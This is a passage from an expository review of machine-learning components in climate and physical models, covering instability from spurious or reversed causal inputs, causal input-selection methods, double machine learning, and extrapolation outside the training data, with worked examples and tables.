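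The simulation was now stable, but its climate was still wrong. Within two weeks, average rain minus evaporation in the tropics was 40 per cent below that of the original simulation, and the north–south circulation had weakened by about half. Brenowitz and Bretherton themselves call the removal "a rather crude human intervention".

People have made the same mistake when writing equations themselves. Some older convection schemes tie rainfall to the moisture flowing into a column, and they produce similar storms one grid box wide. Emanuel and coauthors argued in 1994 that these schemes confuse cause and effect, because the rain draws in the moisture.

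### Where the remedy did not work

The 2019 experiment withheld both moisture and temperature and, at the same time, set the network's predictions at those heights to zero before a later correction for bias. In *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of the two inputs. They combined the network's linear response with simple equations for gravity waves, the ripples that spread through the air when heating disturbs it. In their cases, growing waves that travelled faster than about 5 metres per second were associated with crashes in the full model.

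| Upper-level inputs kept | Fastest growing wave (m/s) | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Moisture and temperature | 50 | crashed |
| Moisture only | 50 | not reported |
| Temperature only | 100 | not reported |
| Neither | 1 | stable |

By this calculation, withholding moisture alone would not have been enough. The 2019 account, which centres on moisture, looks incomplete because both inputs respond to the convection below. The calculation is only a guide, because it set parts of the existing network's response to zero, and a network trained without upper-level moisture might have behaved differently.

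Removing temperature and moisture from the top 15 levels also failed to prevent crashes with a network trained on another model, SPCAM, which runs a small cloud simulation inside every coarse column. The climate model crashed within 2 to 15 days when the network used all its inputs, and after about three days when those inputs were removed.

Reversed causation is less likely here, because SPCAM's data pair the state of each column before the cloud simulation acts with the response that follows. Brenowitz and colleagues suspect that the network fitted its data imperfectly. A second network with the same architecture, but with more careful tuning and an easier version of the data, ran for years. A crash is therefore a reason to look for a spurious relation, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

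The linear response of the SPCAM networks was also very noisy, with strong reactions to tiny changes in the inputs. Inputs that move together can cause this, though nobody has shown that they did so here. Suppose that Y = X₁, and that a second input X₂ always equals X₁ in the training data. The formulas

Y = X₁, Y = X₂ and Y = 11X₁ − 10X₂

all fit perfectly. If X₂ is ever 0.1 higher than X₁, the last formula is wrong by 1, while Y = X₁ is still exact. Temperature and moisture at neighbouring heights are rarely identical, but they are similar enough to create the same difficulty. Even broad summaries of a column overlap. When Brenowitz and colleagues examined how convection deepens as the lower atmosphere becomes less stable, the moisture profile changed too, and they could not tell which of the two the network was responding to.

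Adding random noise to the inputs can make such a network more stable. Brenowitz and colleagues gave it 128 slightly altered copies of each input and averaged the predictions. With alterations of 15 per cent or less, no simulation lasted more than 21 days, but at 20 per cent longer runs became possible. They warn against treating this as a general solution, since large alterations push the inputs outside the training data.

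Modellers can also add noise during training. If independent noise of variance v disturbs both inputs, a formula with weights w₁ and w₂ has an average squared error that is larger by

v × (w₁² + w₂²)

This addition is 221v for the formula with weights 11 and −10, but only v for the correct formula, Y = X₁. It is smallest, at 0.5v, for an even split, Y = 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. Noise therefore steers training away from extreme weights, but it does not lead to the true cause. In this example, it leaves half the weight on X₂, which has no effect on Y.

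### Rain as a sign of convection

Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON*, found another case of reversed cause and effect. They trained several kinds of learned component for ICON, a weather and climate model developed in Germany, using two months of simulated weather over the tropical Atlantic. The simulation used a 2.5 km grid, and its output was averaged to about 80 km. The inputs were the winds and the air's energy, water vapour, cloud water, cloud ice, rain and snow. The best network reached an R² of about 0.90 on test data.

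They then used Shapley values, which give each input a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. For the formula 3a + b, where a and b are independent and average zero, the prediction at a = 1 and b = 2 is 5, of which a's share is 3 and b's is 2. In the convection network, rain had more than half of the total and snow had the second-largest share. The network had evidently learned to infer convection wherever there was rain.

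That is true of the stored data, but in a coupled model the convection scheme has to act before there is much convective rain to detect. Heuer and colleagues trained a second network without rain and snow, which lowered R² by only about 0.03. They then ran both networks inside ICON from ten starting dates, for up to 180 days:

| Online test | Network with all inputs | Network without rain and snow |
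|---|---|---|
| Used worldwide | unstable after 6 to 18 hours | ran for at least 16.5 days, 115 on average |
| Used only in the tropics | all runs reached 180 days | all runs reached 180 days |
| Extreme tropical rain (99.99th percentile) | 1.3 mm per hour | 13.1 mm per hour |

The full network relied on rain but was stable in the tropical runs, where conditions were close to those it was trained on. Relying on rain therefore can't alone explain why the model crashed in the worldwide runs. The crashes also required the step from tropical air to the very different air nearer the poles, which the network apparently handled much worse because it relied on rain.

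The rainfall figures are better evidence that the network had cause and effect reversed, since they come from tropical runs that did not crash. Rainfall extremes reached 18.4 mm per hour in the original fine-grid simulation, 6.7 with ICON's conventional scheme and only 1.3 with the full network. We would expect such a low figure if the network predicts convection only when rain is already present, because the rain can't form without convection. The comparison covers only two weeks from a single starting date, but the differences are large. The reduced network also had faults, and within a month it had smeared the tropical water vapour into a nearly uniform band.

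Shapley values show which inputs a network uses, but not whether those inputs are causes, so Heuer and colleagues had to use their knowledge of clouds to recognise that rain is a product of convection. They did not run a further offline test on new data because they reasoned that the suspected fault would do no harm in such a test.

### Choosing inputs on physical grounds

Whether rain belongs among the inputs depends on the process. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, trained a network for cloud microphysics, the formation and conversion of droplets, ice, rain and snow. In this process, rain already in the air affects what happens next, for example when it evaporates as it falls. Their network takes rain and snow as inputs, and the coupled model has run stably for a simulated decade. Applying the 2023 restriction to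 this scheme would remove real causes from the inputs.

Changing the form of an input can also help. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) reports that replacing absolute humidity with relative humidity improved accuracy and stability online, including in a warmer climate than that of the training data. The physical argument is that clouds form when air gets close to saturation. The amount of water this takes depends on temperature, and relative humidity already accounts for that.

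Modellers sometimes withhold upper-level inputs for reasons unrelated to causation. *climt-paraformer* (2026) limits the heights at which a learned convection scheme receives inputs and makes predictions, because changes in the upper atmosphere are extremely small and rescaling them for training can magnify numerical errors. The same problem might explain part of the improvement in 2019, when the original network also predicted poorly at the heights that Brenowitz and Bretherton removed. If an online run becomes stable after an input is removed, the stability does not show which fault the removal fixed.

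All these choices rely on someone understanding the process. Brenowitz and Bretherton hoped that automatic methods for finding causes would eventually take over.

### What coupled models have shown since

The early crashes are no longer typical. In *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model*, Levine, Mooers and colleagues (2026) replaced the deep convection scheme of CAM6, a leading American climate model, with a network trained on 40 days of global storm simulation. The network's inputs are temperature, surface pressure, the share of land, and water other than rain and snow. With the network in place, CAM6 ran stably for 15 simulated years without retuning of its other components.

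The network also improved on the scheme it replaced. Many models, including the standard CAM6, produce too much light rain and put the daily peak in rain over tropical land around midday. Levine and colleagues greatly reduced the errors in light and extreme rain, and moved the peak to the late afternoon, when it occurs in reality. These results are better evidence of the learned relation's quality than stability is, because the full ICON network was stable in the tropics even though its rain was badly wrong.

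In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) describe another scheme for ICON, which runs for at least 20 years. They added noise to the inputs during training, which proved important for these long runs. Their network also estimates its own error, so the model can fall back on the conventional scheme when that estimate is high. In one setting, the model uses only the network when the estimated error is below the 20th percentile of those seen in validation, only the conventional scheme above the 60th, and an equal mix at the 40th. This limits the damage from a bad relation but does not correct it, and the network's estimated error can be low even when its prediction is wrong.

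*Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest comparison of offline and online results. It builds on a 2024 competition that scored about 700 teams offline on how well they predicted the output of small cloud simulations inside a climate model. Lin and colleagues trained designs based on the five winning entries and an earlier network, each in five ways, with three random starts per way. They then ran all 90 resulting networks inside the climate model, and most were stable over four or five simulated years.

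One of the five ways was to add inputs, including latitude and the heating and moistening at the two previous time steps. This raised the offline scores of every design, but the online results diverged:

- The design with the best offline scores crashed within ten days, although it had been stable without the added inputs.
- A design that had drifted badly without them now had the lowest temperature errors of all.
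- In a third design, only one of the three networks finished its run.

Convection does depend on its own recent past, so the added inputs are not obviously spurious. Lin and colleagues ask whether some designs learn unphysical links between distant heights, but leave the question open. All the designs received the same data, so knowing a network's inputs isn't enough to predict how it will use them. The random start also mattered. In another of the five setups, one network crashed in the fourth year of its run, while the two that differed from it only in their random start finished.

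A network can also do well offline and poorly online without relying on a spurious relation. *Properties and challenges of machine learning closures for ten-moment fluid models* (2026) tested networks that supply a missing heat-flow term in equations for plasma, an electrically charged gas. One had an offline R² of about 0.997, and its output looked identical to the true values, yet the coupled simulation deteriorated badly partway through. Small errors had probably accumulated until the inputs were wrong. The paper concludes that a low offline error is necessary but not sufficient. Sarauer and colleagues reached the same conclusion for clouds. Their network had done well offline, but a stable decade-long simulation also required rules against negative amounts of water, more examples of extreme conditions and repeated tests in the coupled model.

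Training the network online, while it runs inside the model, addresses accumulated errors more directly. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) notes that this normally requires a differentiable model, and that none of the climate models used for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessments is currently differentiable. Networks in differentiable river models are already trained this way.

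Online training does not protect a river model from a missing variable. If a network sets a catchment's parameters from forest cover because slope is missing from its inputs, its output has no effect on the forest cover, so no feedback loop makes the error grow until it is noticeable.

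## Which methods separate causes from mere correlations?

Brenowitz and Bretherton hoped for automatic methods of finding causes, which answer a different question from a forecast. In the notation of causal statistics, a forecaster wants P(Y | X = x), the distribution of the output Y in cases where the input X happens to equal x. Someone deciding whether to change X wants P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y when somebody sets X to x.

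Keeping whichever inputs fit best can give the wrong answer to the causal question. Suppose that a drug dose X lowers blood pressure Y, which also depends on an unmeasured influence U, unrelated to the dose:

Y = −0.5X + U

A blood test C rises with U and falls with the dose, so that C = U − X. Replacing U by C + X gives

Y = 0.5X + C

If X and U both have a variance of 1, a line fitted to the dose alone has the correct slope, −0.5, and explains 20 per cent of the variance in blood pressure, Y. Adding the blood test, C, explains all the variance but changes the slope to +0.5, which wrongly suggests that the drug raises blood pressure. C is a collider, a variable that two others influence.

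A collider caused the same problem in *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026), which added a learned dose effect to a simple model of arterial pressure. Of the input sets compared on simulated data, the one containing a collider fitted best. The hybrid model built on it predicted that higher doses would raise the pressure, although higher doses actually lowered it.

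### Testing inputs before training

Causal discovery tries to infer from data which variables influence which others. Its basic tool is a test of conditional independence, which asks whether X still carries information about Y once a third variable Z is known. For linear relations, the test uses the partial correlation:

r(X,Y given Z) = (r_XY − r_XZ · r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²))

Suppose moisture near the ground (Z) drives both rain (Y) and moisture higher up (X). Z has a correlation of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, and X and Y have a correlation of 0.72. The numerator of the partial correlation between X and Y given Z is then 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so the upper-level moisture is redundant. The partial correlation between low-level moisture and rain, given upper-level moisture, is about 0.5, so the low-level moisture stays.

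Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues (2023), in *Causally-informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections*, used such tests to choose inputs for a convection scheme. Their data came from SPCAM, the model with a small cloud simulation in every column, on a planet covered by ocean. They had 94 candidate inputs, mostly temperature, humidity and wind at 30 heights, and trained a separate network for each of 65 outputs. For each output, the selection ran as follows:

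1. Remove every input that has no significant correlation with the output.
2. Test each remaining input again, given the strongest of the others.
3. Repeat the test given the two strongest others, then three, until no further combinations remain.

The inputs describe each column before the cloud simulation acts and the outputs describe its response, so the direction of cause and effect was already known and the tests only had to find redundant inputs. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues considered linear tests adequate because the model's time step is only 30 minutes.

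They ran the tests separately in all 8,192 columns and kept an input if it passed in a large enough share of them. They set the required share for each output by checking how well the resulting networks predicted stored data, so predictive accuracy still influenced which inputs were kept. On average, 48 of the 94 inputs remained. Most were at the same height as the output or in the lower atmosphere, where convection starts.

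We can read the surviving inputs as causes only under three assumptions. Variables must depend on each other only through causal connections, and no two effects may cancel so exactly that a real cause looks irrelevant. The data must also include every common cause. Otherwise, a spurious input can pass every test. The rain gauge from the earlier example would survive because nobody recorded the rain in the hills, so no test can hold it constant. SPCAM's inputs omitted ozone and condensed water. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues think the missing ozone very likely explains their networks' temperature errors in the stratosphere.

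Some algorithms, such as Fast Causal Inference, allow for unmeasured common causes. Fast Causal Inference returns a set of possible causal structures and marks the links that the data leave undecided. Van Aalst and colleagues explain that its guarantees hold for unlimited data, and that a mistake in one test can cause errors in other links. *Toward Artificial Intelligence Enabled Earth System Coupling* (2026) notes that many discovery methods assume there are no unmeasured common causes, and that researchers commonly evaluate them on overly simple synthetic data. *AutoCause* (2026), which automates causal discovery for environmental time series, notes that the conclusions also depend on the sampling, the time resolution and whether the system stays the same throughout the record.

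### One year inside a climate model

Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues then ran the networks inside the climate model for a year, after a month of settling in. The networks with selected inputs closely reproduced the original simulation's temperatures and single tropical rain belt, with somewhat too much rain at the peak. Otherwise similar networks with all 94 inputs had done equally well offline, but inside the model they made the tropics too cold, produced two rain belts and underestimated the rain.

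This is weaker support for causal selection than it looks, because an earlier network by Rasp and coauthors, trained on the same data without causal selection, had none of these faults. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues accept that training enough non-causal networks could probably produce another good one. Causal selection also did not guarantee a good simulation. When they required the same share of columns for every output, the model had faults similar to those of the non-causal version. Some stricter settings made it unstable, while the version with all 94 inputs ran stably.

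*Navigating the Noise* (2023) gives another reason for caution about single runs. It tested 330 networks per configuration inside a climate model. In two configurations, the rank correlations between temperature errors offline (on stored data) and online (in the climate model) were only 0.33 and 0.25. Two networks that do equally well offline may therefore perform quite differently online, whether or not their inputs are causes. A convincing test of causal selection would need many networks with causally selected inputs and many without.

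The offline results are better evidence that the tests chose useful inputs. Networks given the same number of inputs, chosen at random or by simple correlation, predicted heating and moistening less accurately than networks using the inputs the tests chose. But inputs chosen by a linear regression with a penalty on its weights worked about as well as the tests' choices, even though some of them linked the lower atmosphere to the stratosphere.

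Coupled runs have since become longer, but the best-known ones do not test causal selection. Sarauer and colleagues chose the inputs for their decade-long simulation on physical grounds, and Lin and colleagues compared network designs and larger input lists. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) reports stable long-term projections from a causal model and uses it for counterfactual experiments. That model replaces the climate model instead of running inside it, so it doesn't show whether causal inputs make a learned component safer to couple. The single-year runs still seem to be the main evidence on that.

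### Selecting inputs during training

Running thousands of independence tests is expensive. Kühbacher, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations*, let the network's own training pick the inputs. Their method, PCMasking, has four steps:

1. Train the network on all the inputs, with a penalty on the size of the weights in its first layer.
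2. Measure the strength of each input by the square root of the sum of its squared first-layer weights.
3. Try 20 cut-off values. For each one, set the inputs below it to zero and continue training without the penalty.
4. Keep the version with the lowest training error.

With d inputs, the network in the first step minimises

mean squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute first-layer weights) / d²

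The penalty pushes weights towards zero unless they improve the prediction enough to be worth their cost. A larger λ makes this pressure stronger.

Kühbacher and colleagues tested the method on the same SPCAM data and used Shapley values to compare what the networks had learned. Ordinary networks linked heating and moistening in the lower atmosphere to temperatures in the stratosphere, which conflicts with the physics of convection. Both PCMasking and the independence tests removed these links. PCMasking also selected no inputs for moistening in the dry stratosphere, where the independence tests kept some.

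With this selection of inputs, the networks predicted almost as well offline as those of Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues, which matched networks with all 94 inputs. Once both methods had been tuned, PCMasking needed about a third as much computing time as the other method, not counting the search for cut-off values. Kühbacher and colleagues did not run their networks inside a climate model.

The paper describes the method as purely data-driven, requiring no prior information about the physics, but λ = 0.001 was chosen partly because the inputs selected at that value looked physically consistent. The plausible pattern of inputs is therefore not a fully independent test of the method.

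PCMasking also has no step that distinguishes a cause from a useful predictor. If an unmeasured variable drives both an input and the output, the input improves the prediction, so PCMasking keeps it. It would also keep the blood test in the dose example. Inputs that nearly duplicate each other are also a problem. If X₁ and X₂ are always equal in the data, a penalty on absolute weights rules out the formula Y = 11X₁ − 10X₂, whose absolute weights add up to 21. But Y = X₁ and Y = X₂ both have a total of 1, so the choice between them is left to chance. The method worked well on SPCAM partly because the data already placed causes before effects.

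*Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (2026) tests a related approach that searches for explicit formulas and balances their fit against their length. On a simulated model of carbon fluxes, where the true causes are known, the method recovered the formula for respiration with only small errors in the coefficients. Other recovered formulas contained terms with the wrong causes.

### Double machine learning

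Sometimes the modeller already knows which input matters and wants to know how large its effect is. Double machine learning, a method from econometrics, assumes that

outcome = θ × driver + g(other variables) + noise

Here θ is the effect and g is an unknown function. The method estimates θ in four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the outcome from the other variables.
2. Train another model to predict the driver from the same variables.
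3. Subtract each prediction from the observed values to get the residuals.
4. Regress the outcome's residuals on the driver's residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ.

The last step uses different data from the first two to avoid reusing the noise the models have fitted. The two parts of the data then swap roles so that no data is wasted.

This procedure reduces regularization bias. Regularization keeps a flexible function simple, for example by penalizing its weights, but it usually makes the function somewhat too flat. In a hybrid model trained end to end, the estimated effect of the driver can then include variation that the function should have captured.

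For example, let temperature be the sum of a seasonal part S and a day-to-day part W, which are independent and both have a variance of 1. The outcome is

Y = 0.5 × temperature + S

If regularization shrinks the learned seasonal function from S to 0.9S, the remaining 0.1S is attributed to temperature. The estimated effect of temperature becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.55, because temperature has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with S.

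With double machine learning, the correct prediction from the season is S for temperature and 1.5S for Y. Shrinking both by 10 per cent leaves these residuals:

temperature: W + 0.1S

outcome: 0.5W + 0.15S

The slope is (0.5 + 0.015)/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.51. The error falls from 0.05 to 0.01 because it now depends on the product of two small mistakes. Halving the shrinkage would halve the end-to-end estimate's error but cut this estimate's error to about a quarter.

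Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, applied the method to the carbon dioxide that plants and soil organisms release through respiration. A common model of respiration R is

R = R_b × Q₁₀^((T − T_ref)/10)

T is the air temperature, T_ref a reference temperature and R_b the base respiration, which depends on other conditions in an unknown way. Q₁₀ is the factor by which respiration rises for every 10 degrees of warming. Taking logarithms turns the model into the required form:

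log R = log Q₁₀ × (T − T_ref)/10 + log R_b

Cohrs and colleagues simulated respiration with a true Q₁₀ of 1.5, using measured temperatures from Neustift in Austria. They drew 100 data sets of each size, from 100 to 51,200 observations, and compared double machine learning with end-to-end training. Without regularization, both methods approached 1.5 as the data grew, but double machine learning was less biased in small samples and its estimates varied less.

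They then added dropout, a form of regularization that randomly switched off 20 per cent of the network's hidden units during training. End-to-end training now greatly overestimated Q₁₀ in small samples and only slowly approached the true value. Double machine learning stayed close to the true value throughout.

The error was worse when the end-to-end network for base respiration (R_b) also received temperature as an input. Without dropout, the average Q₁₀ estimates stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 regardless of the amount of data. The network could account for part of the temperature effect, so the data did not determine a unique Q₁₀. Double machine learning avoids this problem because it assumes that temperature is not an input to R_b, but it does not test that assumption.

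On real night-time measurements from Neustift, double machine learning gave an average Q₁₀ of about 1.4. End-to-end training gave about 1.3 without temperature as a network input and 2.8 with it. A Q₁₀ of 1.4 means that respiration rises by 40 per cent when the temperature rises by 10 degrees, while 2.8 means that it rises by 180 per cent. An earlier study that also corrected for the season found 1.41 ± 0.1. This agreement is encouraging, but both studies could share an error if they missed the same confounder.

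An unmeasured confounder biases double machine learning just as it biases any other regression. If nobody had recorded the season in the example above, the estimated temperature effect would be 1.0 instead of 0.5. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Cohrs and colleagues say modellers must assume that all relevant confounders are observed, and they recommend drawing the assumed causal links before fitting any model.

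The choice of other variables also changes what θ means. For the real data, Cohrs and colleagues included the dryness of the air, which increases with temperature and also affects respiration. Their Q₁₀ is therefore the direct effect of temperature and excludes any effect warming has by drying the air. Someone predicting respiration in a warmer climate would need both effects.

They also used the method to split the measured exchange of carbon dioxide at 36 sites into photosynthesis and respiration, treating sunlight as the driver. Its photosynthesis estimates agreed closely with those from established methods. At a dry grassland in the United States, the learned respiration rose as soon as rain ended a long drought, as ecologists expect, while estimates from the established methods adjusted too slowly. But nobody measured the two fluxes separately, so the split can be checked only by whether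 it agrees with established methods and is ecologically plausible.

### Relations that hold in different environments

A causal relation should stay the same when other parts of a system change. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction. The modeller collects data from several environments, such as regions or climates, and keeps only the sets of inputs whose relation to the output is the same in all of them.

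Comparing regions can expose the rain gauge as a spurious input. The best line for predicting river flow from the gauge reading had a slope of 1.6 when the variance of the gauge's error was 0.25. In a region where that variance is 4, the slope is 2/(1 + 4) = 0.4. The slope for predicting flow from rain in the hills is 2 in both regions, so a modeller who has measured that rain would keep it and reject the gauge.

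The method can detect a spurious relation only if that relation varies between environments. If every region had equally good gauges, the slope would be 1.6 everywhere and the spurious relation would pass. For the same reason, the method can't detect an unmeasured confounder that behaves the same everywhere, and one that varies from place to place can make a true cause look unstable. A true cause also fails the test if the process itself differs between regions, for example because porous rock in one region lets less of the rain reach the river. The modeller could then reject every input, or keep a spurious one that is more stable.

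Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues applied a version of this idea by keeping inputs that passed the tests in many columns. They repeated the selection in climates 4 degrees warmer and colder and found that only about 5 per cent of the links between different heights were inconsistent. Yet in the warmer climate, their networks predicted as poorly as those with all 94 inputs. Finding the same causes in different climates therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has learned how those causes act under conditions missing from its training data.

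A real relation can also appear to change because of how the modeller describes it. When Kühbacher and colleagues repeated their selection in the warmer climate, the inputs for moistening shifted upwards at about 100 hectopascals, near the top of the tropical weather layer. They expected this because convection reaches higher in a warmer climate. A rule requiring the same inputs at the same heights in both climates would have rejected some of them, even though the physics was the same.

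### Changing the input

The most direct way to test whether an input causes an output is to change the input. When an experimenter sets the input, unmeasured confounders no longer influence it, so they can't create a correlation between it and the output. Kuang's experiments, which exposed the fault in the 2019 convection network, did this by disturbing cloud simulations.

In *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, Kraus (2026) compared observation with intervention on a simulated plastic-like plate whose stiffness depends on temperature and moisture. Warm outdoor air is often dry, so a plate kept outdoors is rarely hot and moist at the same time. A climate chamber can set temperature and moisture independently.

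One of the plate's stiffness constants changes by the factor

exp(−0.5T − 0.3w)

where T and w are temperature and moisture on scales that are zero under reference conditions. If w = −0.8T in all the data, the exponent is always −0.26T. A model that ignores moisture and uses exp(−0.26T) therefore fits perfectly. In a hot and humid climate with T = w = 0.8, the true factor is about 0.53, but the model predicts 0.81. Moisture is not an unmeasured confounder here, since the sensors record it. The data simply never show temperature changing on its own.

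Kraus gave a learning method 13 possible links, of which eight were real, and simulated four tests for each approach. In the outdoor tests, temperature and moisture had a correlation of −0.998, and in the chamber tests they had none. The errors below are for the force needed to stretch the plate:

| Result | Trained on outdoor climates | Trained on chamber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that recovered exactly the true links | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
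| Mean error, hot and dry | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Mean error, hot and humid | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Largest error, hot and humid | 41.5% | 3.1% |

An engineer who checked the outdoor models only in a familiar climate would probably have accepted them. Keeping all 13 links reduced their mean error in the hot and humid climate only to 13.9 per cent, so the error came mainly from the data rather than the selection of links.

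Interventions did not correct for measurement errors. The table shows results for measurements with realistic noise. Without noise, even the outdoor data were enough to recover the true links, because temperature and moisture were not perfectly correlated. With three times the realistic noise, both approaches failed in every run. Kraus explains that noise in the measured deformation biased the estimates of how the material relaxes, and that false links then compensated for it. Even at the realistic noise level, four of the five chamber models tested in the hot and humid climate underestimated the internal damage by 23 to 29 per cent, although they predicted the force well.

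Experiments are expensive, so Kraus also tested a method for choosing them. It uses the current model to calculate which chamber tests would best separate effects that are mixed together in the existing data. Without access to the true material law, the method chose sets of tests that ranked second or third out of 126 possible sets.

Climate scientists can't set the moisture of the tropical atmosphere, so they mostly intervene in simulations. A cloud-resolving simulation can show how convection responds to moisture added at one height, but the result won't include the effects of any process the simulation omits.

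Falasca and Zanna (2026), in *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling*, estimate the effect of small interventions from undisturbed data instead. They use the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which links a system's response to a small push with its natural fluctuations. For a single variable with a bell-shaped distribution, the average response after a time t is

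response = (covariance of x now and x after time t) / (variance of x)

If a temperature has a correlation of 0.6 with its value a month later, warming it by 0.1 degrees makes it, on average, 0.06 degrees warmer a month later than it would otherwise have been. Systems with many variables need a more general formula that uses the joint probability distribution of all the variables.

Falasca and Zanna use these estimates to test learned models. A model can reproduce a system's normal behaviour and still respond wrongly to a disturbance, so they compare its response with the theorem's estimate. They also use the theorem to find likely causal links, which they impose during training only if the links pass validation. Their networks, trained only on undisturbed data, accurately predicted how two simplified models of atmospheric turbulence respond to weak and strong disturbances.

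They then built a model of the tropical climate from reanalysis data. It captured the general pattern of how El Niño responds to disturbances, and adding a memory of past conditions made the predicted size of the responses much more accurate. The benchmark was an estimate from a short record, and the data did not include every relevant variable. If an unmeasured variable drives two measured ones, the theorem can attribute its influence to one of them, and a learned model missing the same variable may agree with the benchmark even though both are wrong.

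## What happens when conditions leave the training range?

A learned relation can fail in new conditions for two reasons. The inputs may take values absent from the data, as when a catchment holds more water than at any time in the record. The relation between input and output may also change, even though the inputs resemble those in the data. If a town paves part of a catchment, for example, the same storage may produce more flow than before. A confounded relation can also change in this way when measurement noise grows.

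Most experiments study missing examples, because researchers can create them by withholding some of their data. A changed relation is harder to study because the old data don't show what the new relation will be.

### Beyond the edge of the data

Suppose the true relation is y = exp(0.07T) and the data cover temperatures T from 0 to 30 °C. The amount of water vapour that air can hold grows at roughly this rate, about 7 per cent per degree. A network can match the curve almost perfectly between 0 and 30 °C, but its prediction at 40 °C depends on how it is built.

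Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and follow a straight line above it. A sum of these units is also straight beyond the last threshold. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that a simple ReLU network's predictions quickly approach a straight line in any direction away from the data. In its experiments, this happened almost immediately outside the training range. Other networks use units whose output stays between −1 and 1, so their predictions eventually level off.

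The table compares a prediction that continues in a straight line from the edge of the data with one that stays at its value there:

| Temperature | True value | Straight line | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 °C | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 35 °C | 11.6 | 11.0 (5% too low) | 8.2 (30% too low) |
| 40 °C | 16.4 | 13.9 (16% too low) | 8.2 (50% too low) |
| 50 °C | 33.1 | 19.6 (41% too low) | 8.2 (75% too low) |

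The behavior of a real network can be hard to predict from its individual units. A GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other. But *Exactness at Inference* (2026) found that the output of a network of GELU units kept growing on both sides.

The modeller can avoid the error in this example by training the network on log y, which equals 0.07T. ReLU networks extrapolate straight lines well, so the prediction at 40 degrees would be about right. But the modeller has to know that the relation stays exponential. If the process stopped growing at 30 degrees, the exponential formula would give twice the true value at 40.

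Validation data from between 0 and 30 degrees cannot help choose between these continuations, because all of them fit equally well there. This problem is usually called underspecification, the name D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Miller, in *Underspecification, inductive bias, and hybrid modeling*, says it occurs when a model is so flexible that many parameter settings explain the data equally well, sometimes with different properties. The remedies Miller compares include hybrid models, whose prescribed equations rule out some of these settings.

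In *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) trained 330 networks for each of four sets of inputs on data from the climate model SPCAM, then tested them on a climate with sea surfaces 4 degrees warmer. With the standard inputs, the variance of the offline error across networks was about 100 times larger in the warmer climate. With an expanded set of inputs, it was about 1,000 times larger. The networks also differed in size and training settings, so their scores already varied in the original climate, but results there gave little indication of such a large spread.

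### Networks trained on one climate

Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) encountered this problem early, in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*. They trained a network on one simulated year from SPCAM and ran it stably inside a climate model for several years. The network also worked with a rearranged ocean in which some regions were up to 3 degrees warmer, with temperature errors below 1 degree in the lower atmosphere.

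Warming the whole ocean by 4 degrees blurred the heating in the tropical rain belt and produced unrealistic patterns near the ground. A network trained only on the warmer climate did well at the equator in the original climate but failed at the poles, where the air was colder than anything in its training data.

A third network, trained on half a year from each climate, worked in both and at the temperatures in between. Including warm climates in the training data is therefore the obvious solution, but these data have to come from simulations, and nobody can check a simulated future climate against observations.

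### Inputs that stay within range

In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) instead changed the inputs to quantities whose distributions change little as the climate warms. For moisture, they replaced specific humidity (the mass of water vapour in each kilogram of air) with relative humidity.

Suppose the air in the training data can hold at most 20 grams of vapour per kilogram. In a climate 8 degrees warmer, that limit rises to about 35 grams. Air at 80 per cent relative humidity then contains 28 grams, which is well outside the training range for specific humidity but within the range for relative humidity. Dividing by the saturation value accounts for its exponential growth with temperature, so the network does not have to extrapolate that growth.

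They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of an imaginary parcel of air that rises from near the ground without mixing with its surroundings. If the surroundings warm, the parcel warms too, so the difference between them changes less than either temperature. They also divided the energy that evaporation carries away from the surface by a measure of how far the air there is from saturation. This last change worked less well over land, where evaporation also depends on other things.

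They trained models on an ocean-covered planet 4 degrees colder than the reference climate and tested them on one 4 degrees warmer than it. The errors are mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴:

| Model trained on the cold climate | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, transformed inputs | 295 | 671 |
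| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 |

With the original inputs, the network was much more accurate than linear regression in the cold climate, but in the warm climate its error was nearly three times that of linear regression. The transformed inputs removed about 80 per cent of the network's error in the warm climate. Much of the remaining error arose because the warm climate is harder to predict, since even a network trained on that climate had an error of 362.

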